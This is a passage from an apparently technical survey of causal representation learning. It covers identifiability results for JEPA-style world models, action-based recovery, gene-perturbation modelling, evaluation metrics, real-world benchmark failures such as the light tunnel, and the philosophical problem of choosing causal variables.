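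w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

An encoding that is half linear and half quadratic, for example, has a correlation of 0.855. Only a purely linear encoding reaches 0.9, so at the optimum each learned coordinate is a linear combination of the true variables. The coordinates must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only rotations and reflections, written h(z) = Qz.

Requiring the encodings to be normally distributed would not be enough without the pairs of successive views. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a mixing function that rotates each point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. This twists the latent space into a spiral but leaves its distribution exactly normal, so an encoder that did nothing would meet the constraint and keep the spiral. Comparing successive views favours an encoder that undoes the twist.

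A second theorem proves the converse for worlds in which the latent variables are independent, their distribution stays the same over time, and each new value is a function of the old one plus independent noise. In these worlds, the objective, with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, guarantees linear recovery only if the latent variables are normal. The most predictable function of a variable always rises or always falls, but it may be curved. It is a straight line only if the slope of the variable's log-density is also a straight line. The log-density is then a parabola, so the variable is normal.

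This reverses the usual role of the normal distribution. In linear ICA, no method can separate normal sources because of their rotational symmetry, which is also why a rotation remains undetermined here. The theorem implies that this objective may return variables with other distributions in a curved form, but it does not rule out recovering them.

Training never quite reaches the optimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the encodings have exactly the right covariance, the average squared error is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. With ρ = 0.99, the same δ gives a bound of about 1.7, because a linear and a quadratic encoding then have almost the same correlation, 0.99 against 0.98. When frames are very close together, the loss must therefore be closer to its minimum to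 give the same bound.

### Planning with a rotated state

Their last theorem concerns planning. If h(z) = Qz and rotation does not change the costs, a planner that uses the learned coordinates finds the same plan, at the same cost, as one that uses the true variables. Distance to a goal is one such cost, because rotating the current state and the goal together does not change the distance between them. The theorem assumes that the planner already has an accurate model of what each action does in the learned coordinates.

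In simulations that met the assumptions, recovery was nearly perfect. The team drew normally distributed latent variables, mixed them with a nonlinear network and trained LeJEPA on the result. R² was above 0.999 for every size up to 2,048 dimensions. At 4,096 dimensions it fell to 0.66 with batches of 256 examples, but batches of 1,024 raised it back to 0.999, so the drop was an estimation problem.

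Results were more mixed on images of a simulated arm with two joints. R² reached 0.95 when the joint angles followed the theorem's normal process, but it never exceeded 0.5 when they came from the movements of a trained control policy, although the arm and the rendering were the same. At the best frame spacing, a linear readout could still recover each joint angle with an R² of about 0.8, so most of the information was present but distorted. Plans made with the encoder trained on the policy's movements took longer paths than plans made with the true angles, while the encoder trained on the normal process did about as well as the true angles.

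The policy's movements broke several assumptions. The angles were not normally distributed, the two joints moved at different rates, and angles wrapped around at their limits. The comparison cannot show which of these made recovery worse. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. Recordings of a robot performing its task well may therefore be poor data for learning its world model.

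The theorem also assumes that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are latent variables. In tests with eight latent variables, an encoder with fewer outputs preserved some directions of the latent space and lost the others, while extra outputs did little harm. An analyst might not need to know the number of latent variables beforehand, because in these tests one could tell it from how the variance was spread across the outputs.

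### Learning what actions do

LeJEPA in this form has no actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add them by letting the latent state follow

z′ = Az + Ba + noise

where the matrix A describes how the state develops by itself and B describes the effect of the action a. A LeJEPA-style model with a predictor then recovers the state and both effects up to one common rotation, under two conditions.

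One condition of the guarantee is that every latent variable must be more predictable than any nonlinear feature. Suppose there are no actions, and one variable has a correlation of 0.9 between successive moments while another has 0.7. The square of the first has a correlation of 0.81, which is higher than 0.7, so the guarantee no longer applies. This problem doesn't arise in the world of Klindt and colleagues, where all variables have the same correlation, ρ.

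The other condition is that actions must vary even when the state does not. Suppose the temperature follows z′ = 0.5z + a plus noise, and the occupant always chooses a = 0.3z. Every recording then fits z′ = 0.8z plus noise. The equation z′ = 0.2z + 2a fits equally well, but it doubles the effect of the heater. The mistake would show only when the occupant did something new. If the occupant departs slightly from the rule, the data distinguish the two equations, but a model with a small training error can still have a much larger error about untried actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues show that this amplification can grow in inverse proportion to the weakest variation in the actions.

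This problem is separate from the unrecorded cold front that misled the predictor of room temperature, because here nothing is hidden and the recordings only lack the necessary contrast. Kori and Russo therefore also require that every action have a real chance of being taken in every state, which statisticians call positivity, before they treat an action-conditioned prediction as a statement about intervention.

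### What a rotation leaves unresolved

Many questions have the same answer in every rotated version of a model. The distance from the present state to a goal is the same in every version, and so is the image predicted to follow a given action. These tasks are well defined by Xi and Bloem-Reddy's criterion, and they may be enough for much of robotics.

The planning theorem does not help with questions about a single variable. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife beside it. If one learned coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing it no longer moves the cup alone. The theorem does not cover this case because a penalty for moving the knife treats one direction of the latent space differently from the others, so it changes under rotation.

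A rotation can also create causal arrows. Suppose that the temperatures of two separate rooms never affect each other. From one minute to the next, the first keeps 0.6 of its deviation from its usual value and the second keeps 0.4, with some added noise. In the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, these dynamics become

ẑ1′ = 0.5ẑ1 − 0.1ẑ2 + noise

ẑ2′ = −0.1ẑ1 + 0.5ẑ2 + noise

Each coordinate now appears to influence the other. An analyst who knew that the rooms were separate could look for the rotation that removes the extra terms, but that knowledge is part of the causal graph the model was supposed to supply. If both rooms kept the same fraction, as in the world of Klindt and colleagues, the equations would look the same in every rotation, so even this search would fail.

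The encodings have the same distribution in every rotation, so Zheng and colleagues examine which observed quantities each latent variable affects. They prove that if no two latent variables affect exactly the same set of quantities, and separate effects do not cancel, the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every variable up to order and sign. One can run this search on a trained LeJEPA model without a decoder.

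This is a weaker form of the sparse-mixing assumption than earlier versions, but it still fails for the two sensors that record the sum and the difference of two heater settings. *SplitJEPA* (2026) aims only to separate the variables that stay constant between two views from those that change. A rotation can mix these two blocks, but sufficiently diverse pairs of views make it possible to separate them.

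### Using actions to remove the rotation

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, return to actions as the source of information. In their model, the next value of each latent variable depends on some of the previous variables, on the action and on its own noise. The variables may therefore influence one another over time, and their distributions need not be normal. The objective is to minimise

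−E[log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] − λH(zₜ)

where z now stands for the learned representation. The first term measures how badly the model predicts the next representation. The second contains the entropy H, a measure of how spread out the representation is, so it discourages collapse. Liu and colleagues first prove that an optimal representation keeps all the information relevant to prediction. This alone does not exclude a rotation.

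The additional condition is that, with d latent variables, there must be 2d + 1 actions that change the mechanisms in sufficiently different ways. For each action, the slope and curvature of the log-density of every variable's next value give a list of 2d numbers. Subtracting the list for one reference action from each of the others must leave 2d linearly independent lists. The iVAE theorem used a similar subtraction between kinds of evening. If this condition holds and the mixing function is smooth and invertible, recovery is component-wise.

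This condition is hard to meet with normal noise. If a variable's next value has mean m and variance σ², the slope of its log density at a value s is −(s − m)/σ² and the curvature is −1/σ². Actions that change only the means do not change the curvatures, so the differences cannot be independent. Actions that change only the variances alter slope and curvature in a fixed proportion, which also violates the condition. The actions have to change both means and variances, as opening a window might lower a room's temperature and make it vary more. BISCUIT can use changes in the mean alone because it limits each variable to two mechanisms.

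Liu and colleagues call the resulting method A-JEPA. In simulations, its mean correlation coefficient rose from 0.857 with five different actions to 0.959 with fifty. Their tests across system sizes used five to ten latent variables, for which the theorem requires 11 to 21 actions, so the method seems to work fairly well even with fewer actions than that. When actions could change only the means or only the variances, recovery worsened, as the theory predicts. The coefficient also fell from 0.958 to 0.531 as the researchers removed more of the observed coordinates, so that the observations no longer contained the full state.

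The causal graph was harder to recover than the variables. The best F1 score for arrows was about 0.70, where 1 would mean the method found every arrow and added no false ones. Most of the arrows it reported were real, but it missed many, and errors increased with the number of variables. The score also depended on how strongly training favoured sparse graphs, although this setting hardly affected how well the method recovered the variables.

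Another setting, the balance between prediction and spread, had a large effect on the variables themselves. The correlation coefficient stayed low while the weight on prediction was below 0.50 and peaked near 0.51. In a simulation, researchers can find such a peak by comparing the result with the true variables. On a new system, they would need another way to choose the setting. Locatello and colleagues found the same difficulty with unlabelled images.

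### Full information with mixed variables

Liu and colleagues also compared A-JEPA with two other JEPAs in four simulated control environments, and A-JEPA had the highest correlation coefficient in all four. In one environment, a nonlinear decoder could reconstruct the true state from the representation of a baseline called PLDM with an R² of 0.989, but PLDM's correlation coefficient was only 0.485. The representation contained nearly all the information about the state, but its individual coordinates did not correspond to individual variables, which a decoding test alone would not have shown.

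The most practical test used RoboNet, a collection of recordings from several kinds of robot. Liu and colleagues trained the models on Baxter, Kuka and WidowX robots, then tested them on Franka and Sawyer robots without further training. A-JEPA predicted its own encodings up to 20 steps ahead with an R² above 0.90 on both. The baselines' predictions deteriorated much more, although their encoders had the same design and size.

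This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but less direct evidence of causal recovery. The score compares a predicted encoding with the encoding of the actual future image, so it measures whether the model is consistent in its own coordinates without testing whether those coordinates match the robot's joints or the objects around it. A-JEPA also differs from the baselines in its training objective and in how it models noise, and either difference might account for some of the gain. Liu and colleagues describe the link between better recovery and better long-range prediction in the control environments as an association.

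### A causal bias without a guarantee

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a world model attend to interactions between objects, but does not prove that the model recovers causal variables. A fixed encoder first divides each video frame into a few slots, ideally one per object. An ordinary predictor can often forecast an object from its own recent history and ignore everything else. Causal-JEPA therefore hides the history of some objects during training, except for the earliest frame, which identifies the hidden object. The predictor must infer the missing history from the other objects and any robot actions.

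On CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, hiding objects raised accuracy on counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if one object had not been there, from 48% to 69% with the same architecture. Accuracy over all questions rose from 83% to 89%. The best number of objects to hide depended on the encoder. With a different encoder, hiding two objects raised counterfactual accuracy from 41% to 60%, but hiding four lowered it to 34%.

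Causal-JEPA also reduced the computation needed for planning. In Push-T, a task in which a simulated robot pushes a block into position, it succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 91% for a world model that represents each frame as 196 image patches. It used about 1% as many input features as that model and planned more than eight times as fast. When no objects were hidden during training, its success rate was 76%.

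Nam and colleagues state that "causal" in the name refers to predictive dependencies from past to future that remain stable when objects are hidden, and that they do not claim causal identifiability. Hiding an object changes only what the predictor receives, whereas an intervention changes what happens in the scene. Suppose an unseen hand pushes two balls at the same time. Each ball's path then helps to predict the other's, so training rewards the predictor for linking them, even though stopping one ball would not affect the other. The paper's theory allows for this, because it describes the objects a prediction relies on as sufficient for prediction, not as causes. The gains on counterfactual questions are real, but they depend on the fixed encoder supplying slots that already correspond to objects before any learning about interactions begins.

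## Training the models and testing them on real data

An identifiability theorem describes the models that fit the data perfectly, but it doesn't provide a procedure for finding one. Researchers still have to write a training program, which works from a finite sample, starts from random settings and stops short of a perfect fit. In their work on soft interventions, Zhang, Squires and colleagues turned their theorems into a trainable model and applied it to gene-perturbation data.

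### The discrepancy autoencoder

Under the assumptions made by Zhang and colleagues, the true causal graph is the sparsest one compatible with the data. Fitting every graph to find the sparsest that works is impractical, because there are 29,281 graphs without loops on five variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. The researchers instead give every possible arrow an adjustable strength and use gradient-based training to select which arrows to keep. They call the result a discrepancy autoencoder.

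Its encoder takes the expression levels of a cell's genes and estimates the noise terms, one per latent variable. A causal layer then computes each latent variable from its direct causes and its own noise. A matrix A holds the arrow strengths. The variables have a fixed order, and each may depend only on earlier ones, which rules out loops. Fixing the order doesn't restrict the model, because the numbering of latent variables is arbitrary. In the linear version that Moran and Aragam write out, the causal layer for the heated room would be z1 = e1 and z2 = a·z1 + e2, where a is learned during training. A second network, the mixing network, turns the latent variables back into gene expression.

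The remaining part maps intervention labels to latent targets. Each label is the name of the gene that the laboratory activated. For each label, the map gives the latent variables weights that sum to 1, favouring solutions that put nearly all the weight on one variable. It also gives the size of the shift that the intervention adds to its target. The data don't identify which latent variable an experiment changed, and several genes can share a target.

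No cell is measured both with and without a perturbation, so the model generates a perturbed version of an unperturbed cell. It infers the cell's noise terms (abduction), adds the shift to the target's equation (action), and runs the causal layer and mixing network again (prediction). These are the three steps of a counterfactual. In the heater example, if a is 1, an evening with the heater at 1 and the temperature at 1.5 has noise terms of 1 and 0.5. Adding a shift of 2 to the heater gives a virtual evening with the heater at 3 and the temperature at 3.5. A batch of virtual cells generated this way can then be compared, as a population, with the real perturbed cells.

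Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over unperturbed cells:

−KL(q(e|x) ‖ p(e)) + β·log p(x|e) − α·Σₖ MMDₖ − λ·‖A‖₁

The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary variational autoencoder, where q(e|x) is the encoder's estimate of the noise and p(e) is the fixed distribution that the estimate should stay close to. Both terms use only unperturbed cells, so they cannot determine which way an arrow points.

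That information comes from the third term, the maximum mean discrepancy between the virtual and the real cells of each experiment k. Its square is the average similarity between pairs of virtual cells, plus the average similarity between pairs of real cells, minus twice the average similarity between virtual and real cells. This is zero if the two populations have the same distribution. If all the virtual cells were identical, all the real ones were identical, and a virtual cell had a similarity of 0.6 to a real one, the square would be 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure partly because it avoids training a second network as an adversary, which is known to be unstable.

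The last term sums the absolute strengths of the arrows, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero. It is a workable substitute for searching for the sparsest graph.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, optimising this objective on unlimited data recovers the process that generated the data. The proof assumes that training finds the optimum. Moran and Aragam warn that the objectives in this field have many local optima and are sensitive to modelling choices, and that no general framework for estimation has emerged. The user also has to choose the weights α, β and λ in Zhang and colleagues' objective.

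### What the gene-perturbation data show

The data set contains 8,907 unperturbed and 99,590 perturbed cells, with 50 to 2,000 cells per experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave the model one latent variable for each targeted gene. For single-gene experiments, the model reproduced expression with an average R² of 0.99 over all measured genes and 0.95 over the 20 that responded most, compared with 0.98 and 0.88 for unseen gene pairs.

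The scores over all genes are less impressive than they look, because some genes are always far more active than others and most respond little to any one perturbation. Suppose average expression has a variance of 1 across genes and a perturbation adds changes with a variance of 0.02. If R² compares average expression gene by gene, predicting no change would score about 0.98. The score of 0.88 over the most responsive genes is better evidence that the model has learned something about the perturbations.

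Addition is an even more useful comparison. If activating one gene raises a third gene's expression by 1 unit and activating another raises it by 0.5, the simplest prediction for activating both is a rise of 1.5. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with simple baselines of this kind, using the same gene-activation experiments for the pairs. None of the seven outperformed the baselines. The discrepancy autoencoder was not among them, so we don't know how it compares with addition, but its errors may fall mainly on the non-additive pairs, where a better method than addition is most needed.

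Zhang and colleagues also examined the learned graph. They reduced the number of latent variables until each was the target of some experiment, which left seven groups of genes. They then trained the model several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. This graph agreed with earlier findings that the gene DUSP9 acts on MAPK1 and ETS2, but the model had assigned MAPK1 and ETS2 to the same latent variable, so both matches come from a single arrow. Seven variables allow up to 21 arrows, and biologists have no accepted answer to check most of them against.

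### Scoring a model against a known answer

The usual scores avoid this problem by requiring the answer in advance. To compute the mean correlation coefficient, one correlates every learned coordinate with every true variable, ignores the signs, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total and takes the average:

MCC = max over matchings π of (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

Here d is the number of variables. Some researchers use rank correlations, so that a curved but steadily increasing relation also scores 1.

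The structural Hamming distance counts the differences between the arrows in the learned graph and those in the true graph. A missing or extra arrow is one error. A reversed arrow is one error in some papers and two in others, which count both a missing arrow in one direction and an extra arrow in the other. Most methods return arrow strengths, so researchers must also choose a threshold above which an arrow counts. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* follows a common rule for one method and sets the threshold so that the learned graph has as many arrows as the true one, a number that would be unknown on a new problem.

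Even when the true variables are known, both scores can mislead if those variables are causally related. Suppose a model of the heated room learns the pair (z1, z2 − z1), which needs no causal arrow between its coordinates. The first coordinate has a correlation of 1 with the heater setting. The second is the noise e2, which has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the temperature. The MCC is therefore about 0.85, which many papers would report as good recovery, even though one coordinate is the wrong variable and the model implies that the heater does not warm the room.

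Stronger correlation between the true variables makes this worse. Suppose two variables with variance 1 are blended into z1 + 0.5z2 and z2 + 0.5z1. The MCC is 0.89 if the variables are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) derives this kind of inflation for a fixed blend and concludes that the MCC does not separate the quality of a representation from the correlations among the true variables.

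R² has a similar weakness. A coordinate that contains only the heater setting predicts half the variance of the temperature, and it would predict 99% if the noise variance were 0.01. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to isolate one of three causally related variables, then deliberately contaminated its output with the other two. The clean coordinate predicted the other variables with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80, although it contained neither. After contamination these values fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so anyone looking for low scores on the unwanted variables would have preferred the contaminated version. They also point out that a learned graph can have a perfect SHD while the variables are still mixed.

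Their alternative, T-MEX, tests whether a learned coordinate still depends on a true variable when the other true variables are held fixed, and counts the results that differ from the theory's predictions. On average, the clean model had 0.12 mismatches and the contaminated one had 2. In the ant-grooming experiment, the researchers computed the score for 2,400 models and considered those that classified grooming with at least 80% accuracy. Among these, models with no mismatch gave less biased estimates of the chemical's effect than models with one. T-MEX improves on correlation, but it still requires recordings with known true values, and its result depends on the statistical test used.

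### A real system with known causes

Most papers simulate data that satisfy their own assumptions, so that the correct answers are known. In *Sanity Checking*, Gamella, Bing and Runge built a physical experiment instead. It is a light tunnel, a long chamber with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizers between them. A computer sets and records five inputs: the brightness levels of the lamp's red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two polarizers. A method has to recover these inputs from photographs and readings from sensors for light, electric current and angle.

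The task should be easy by the standards of the field. Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to lamp brightness until the camera is overexposed. The polarizers dim the light by a factor of cos²(θ1 − θ2), where θ1 and θ2 are their angles, and change its colour slightly when they are nearly perpendicular. The dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, so a method has to recover each angle from weaker effects on the image. To check that these effects are detectable, the researchers trained a small network on 5,000 photographs labelled with the true inputs. On new photographs, it predicted the inputs with an R² of 0.976 for one data set and 0.914 for another.

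The tunnel differs from most simulations in its noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, and the sensors add errors. The polarizer angles affect how strong both are in the photographs, so the noise doesn't fit the assumption of many theorems that it is a separate quantity added to a clean image. As a control, Gamella and colleagues wrote a simulator that turns the same inputs into noiseless images and sensor readings.

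The researchers tested one method from each of three families, all with code that was public or available on request. They first ran each method on synthetic data like that in its original paper, to rule out errors in their own set-up.

| Method | Score | Ideal | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | SHD | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | R² for matched variables | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
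| CITRIS | Highest R² for mismatched variables | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, learns to distinguish experimental readings from ordinary ones. Gamella and colleagues drew the inputs from linear mechanisms with normal noise, as the method's theorem requires. They took 10,000 photographs under ordinary conditions and 10,000 under an intervention on each input, 60,000 in total. The method did fairly well on the simulated images and failed on the real ones. Because the learned and true graphs have equally many arrows here, every true arrow the method misses adds two errors. An SHD of 2.0 means it missed one arrow, and 7.6 means nearly four on average. Five training runs on the real photographs, differing only in their random starting points, also produced very different graphs.

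Since the simulator mainly removes the noise, Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to it. They suggest that noise may make it hard to detect interventions in the latent space. Weak interventions are an unlikely explanation, because each one moved its target by at least seven times the standard deviation of that variable's own noise.

The multi-view method, from earlier work by Yao and colleagues, recovers the inputs that several instruments share. The photographs depend on all five inputs, one group of sensors depends only on the three colours, and each angle sensor depends only on one polarizer. Comparing the photographs with the first group should isolate the colours, and comparing them with an angle sensor should isolate that angle. The method was given the correct assignment of shared coordinates, which it would otherwise have had to learn. It recovered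 shared inputs consistently better than unshared ones, most clearly for the colours. But it did not separate the two angles, even though each angle sensor gives an almost perfect linear reading of its polarizer. Results on simulated data were hardly better, so noise is not the main cause. Gamella and colleagues think that the image network may learn the colours, which arrive in separate channels, and miss the fainter signs of the angles.

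The test of CITRIS, which learns from sequences with known intervention targets, used 100,000 successive recorded states. Green tended to follow red, blue tended to follow green, and the second polarizer turned towards the first or away from it depending on whether blue was brighter than red. At each step the computer intervened on at most one input. CITRIS failed almost completely with both real and simulated images. Its learned groups of coordinates predicted their assigned variables far worse than they predicted some other variables. Longer training, a different number of latent coordinates and a fixed assignment of coordinates to inputs did not help, and the reason for the failure is still unclear.

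Gamella and colleagues left out one notable step of the original procedure because they considered it unrealistic. Lippe and colleagues had chosen among trained versions of CITRIS using a measure that requires the true variables. Gamella and colleagues saw no sign that including this step would have changed the outcome, but it shows how knowledge of the true variables can affect a method's published results without being part of its theorem.

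They attribute the failures to fragile implementations as much as to violated assumptions, because two of the three methods also failed on clean simulated data. Small decisions had large effects. For instance, the contrastive method needed a deeper image network than the original and stopped working if the noise in the latent mechanisms did not have mean zero. They think the theory is already quite advanced, but that the field has neglected the engineering needed to find the real obstacles.

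The tunnel tests less than a natural system would. A computer generated the causal relations among the inputs, so the experiment tests assumptions about the mixing function but not those about the latent causal model. Success in the tunnel would also not guarantee success elsewhere. The failures are more informative, but they come from three particular programs run with settings close to the original ones. A different implementation of the same theorem might do better.

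Most later work with the tunnel addresses an easier problem, causal inference or causal discovery with the variables already given. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same data set to estimate how the red level affects one of the light sensors, but it receives the colour levels as variables. *CDFM* (2026), a model trained entirely on synthetic causal systems, reports strong results at finding causal graphs from measured variables in other data from the tunnel. There still seems to be no published method that recovers all five inputs from the photographs.

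Other researchers have tried to make simulations more realistic. *CausalVerse* (2025) supplies detailed simulated scenes, still and moving, and the causal processes that generated them. Models can therefore still be scored against an exact answer, but the scenes leave out whatever the simulator's designers did not think to include, such as a flickering lamp.

### Repeating published results

A method can also fail on the benchmark used in its own paper. In *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026) reran the public code of CausalVAE, a 2021 autoencoder with a causal layer, ten times on each of two simulated data sets. One shows a pendulum and its shadow, and the other shows water flowing from a container. The score is the maximal information coefficient, which measures how strongly matched variables depend on each other, with a maximum of 100.

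| Data set | Original paper | All ten reruns | Best five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 81.2 ± 5.9 |
| Water flow | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 74.1 ± 1.0 |

On the water-flow data, the best five runs match the published figure, so selecting lucky runs could explain the difference. On the pendulum data, even the best half of the runs fall well short. The spread between runs may matter more than the averages, because someone without the true variables could not tell a good run from a bad one. Locatello and colleagues had found the same problem in methods without labels.

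The choice of score also changes which method looks best. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed compared CausalVAE with two autoencoders that have no causal layer. CausalVAE had the highest information coefficient (0.74, against 0.41 and 0.43), but it reconstructed the images worst, and its counterfactual images were much less realistic by two of three measures. They propose combining all the measures into one number. CausalVAE scores lowest on it, at 0.53, while the other two both score 0.59.

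This ranking deserves little weight. Every measure counts equally, so a method can make up for mixed variables with sharp pictures. On the three measures of counterfactual images, the best of the three models gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so adding a fourth model could change the others' scores. The comparison also includes only one causal method. The study's reruns are more useful.

Using real photographs does not solve the problem either if their causal graph is a guess. Many papers use CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 pictures of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" or "bald". Researchers have drawn causal graphs over these labels by hand, including an arrow from gender to whether the eyes are open. One such graph implies that age and gender are independent, but in the pictures they are not. Earlier researchers dealt with this by discarding pictures until the two became independent.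 Sadeghi and Abd Almageed suggest that an unrecorded common cause may explain the dependence, in which case the filtering hides a fault in the graph. They also found that researchers train their models on different parts of the collection, from 20,000 pictures to nearly all of them, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

### Nearly the same fit, different variables

Some variation between runs would remain even with flawless code. Identifiability theorems apply to models that fit the data exactly equally well, but trained models only come close to the best fit.

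In the example with two separate heaters, the variance of the first setting rose from 1 to 4 at weekends, which ruled out the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated coordinates have a correlation of −0.6 at weekends, and a model that treats them as independent loses about 0.22 in average log-likelihood per weekend evening. If the variance rose only to 1.1, the correlation would be about −0.05 and the loss would be 0.001. Unlimited data would still rule out the rotation, but a training run that stops 0.002 short of the best fit could return either the heaters or a complete mixture of them, and we could not tell which from the quality of the fit.

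*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen et al., 2025) proves a general result of this kind for a family of models that includes image classifiers and language models. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and the data are varied enough, their internal representations differ only by a linear transformation. But models whose probabilities are only very close can still have quite dissimilar representations.

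Suppose two networks sort photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, and each represents a photograph as a point on a circle. The order around the circle is cat, dog, car, truck in the first network and cat, car, dog, truck in the second. A network's score for a category is highest at that category's own position, 10 units lower a quarter of the way round and 20 units lower on the opposite side. Both networks then give the right answer a probability of about 0.9999. Their predictions differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.0001 among the wrong categories, and the average difference in log-likelihood between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is less than 0.001. Yet no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other, because cats are opposite cars in the first and opposite dogs in the second. If both networks gave the right answer an even higher probability, their predictions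 would be closer still, but the arrangements would differ just as much.

Nielsen and colleagues observed the same effect in classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. They also define a stricter distance between models, which guarantees similar representations when it is small. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations, so the problem may shrink as some models get larger. Their theorem does not cover causal autoencoders, but the heaters show that these can also fit the data well without finding the right variables.

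One precaution that doesn't require knowing the right answer is to train a model several times and compare the results. On the real photographs from the light tunnel, the contrastive method's five graphs disagreed, which would have warned anyone who did not know the true inputs. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all five runs on the simulated images had the same SHD of 2 and each missed a true arrow.

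## What people still have to specify

Even if the contrastive method had recovered all five inputs of the light tunnel, people would have told it to look for five variables, sorted the photographs into six experimental conditions and made sure that each experiment changed a single input. Someone would also have had to find out which of the five resulting columns of numbers represented the brightness of the red light. In one sense, the method would still have learned its causal model without hand specification, because nobody would have written an equation for the lamp or the polarizers.

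Kori and Russo describe a causal world model as a sequence of modelling commitments, including a utility function that ranks actions by how well they serve the agent's goal. Data about the world cannot supply this function and also leave some of the other commitments open.

### Variables, environments and assumptions

Many of the theorems assume the number of latent variables is known, but Moran and Aragam point out that in practice it may not be. Some methods can estimate it from the data, but the estimate includes only variables that changed during the recording. If nobody opened a window while the sensors were running, the window will not be among the recovered variables, even if it matters later.

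Someone also has to divide the data into environments and vouch that the sensors worked the same way in all of them. If the two linear sensors from the heated room, x1 = 2z1 + z2 and x2 = z1 + z2, both drift upwards by one unit between two batches of readings, the second batch looks exactly as if the room had become one unit warmer at every heater setting. A method that assumes a fixed mixing function will report an intervention on the temperature. Biologists have a similar problem with batch effects, which are differences between groups of samples caused by how the laboratory processed them. Moran and Aragam expect real data to contain spurious factors alongside meaningful ones and regard how to handle them as an open question.

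The choice of theorem is harder to check. A bad fit is a reason to doubt a method's assumptions, but they can be wrong even when the fit is good, as in the insulation example, where the wrong model fitted every batch of data perfectly.

Besides a causal constraint, such as a preference for few arrows, a designer has to choose a training task, such as reconstructing an image, matching it with a second view or filling in a hidden part. Li and colleagues found in experiments on the simulated scenes of CausalVerse that how well a constraint worked depended strongly on the task. They note that research has paid much less attention to tasks than to constraints, so designers have little theory to guide their choice of task.

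### Total cholesterol and the choice of variables

Philosophers of science discuss the choice of variables as a problem in its own right. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that many causal inference procedures and theories of causation yield different conclusions about what causes what depending on the starting variables. One can describe the heated room, for example, with or without an arrow. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, generalize the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt's related point that different causal models can seemingly describe the same system equally well.

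Woodward assumes that some choices of variables are still better than others and defends several criteria for choosing them. He does so within an interventionist approach, which understands causes by what would happen if one intervened on them. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) objects that this approach, as it stood, did not effectively constrain which variables to use.

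Even a familiar, measurable quantity such as total cholesterol can be a bad choice of causal variable. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, presents an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004) as an imaginary clinical trial. One group of patients keeps a high level of total cholesterol through diet, another keeps a medium level, and the medium group turns out to be 20% less likely to develop heart disease. Dong argues that this is not the effect of total cholesterol, even if the trial has no confounding and no random error. Total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Patients can reach the same medium level with different amounts of each, and their risks will differ.

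Jørgensen and colleagues put stylized numbers on this. Let LDL, HDL and the noise e be independent standard normal variables, and let a heart disease score be

HD = 2·LDL − HDL + e

"Set total cholesterol to 1" has no single effect on the score, because the effect depends on how the change is divided between LDL and HDL. A one-unit increase in total cholesterol raises the score by 2 if it is all in LDL and lowers it by 1 if it is all in HDL. If the two share the increase equally, the score rises by 0.5. This matches the expected rise per unit in the passive data, where LDL and HDL vary equally.

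A learner could easily miss that LDL and HDL affect heart disease differently. Suppose every diet in its data raises LDL and HDL by equal amounts. A model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease then predicts the results of all these diets exactly. But if someone takes a drug that lowers LDL by one unit and leaves HDL unchanged, the model predicts that the heart disease score will fall by 0.5, when it actually falls by 2.

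Reversing the arrow does not help. The reversed model implies that total cholesterol rises by 1/6 when an intervention raises the heart disease score by 1. But raising LDL by 0.5 raises the score by 1 and total cholesterol by 0.5. A model without an arrow also fails, because the two variables are correlated. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that, under one plausible rule for what counts as an intervention, no causal graph over these two variables is valid.

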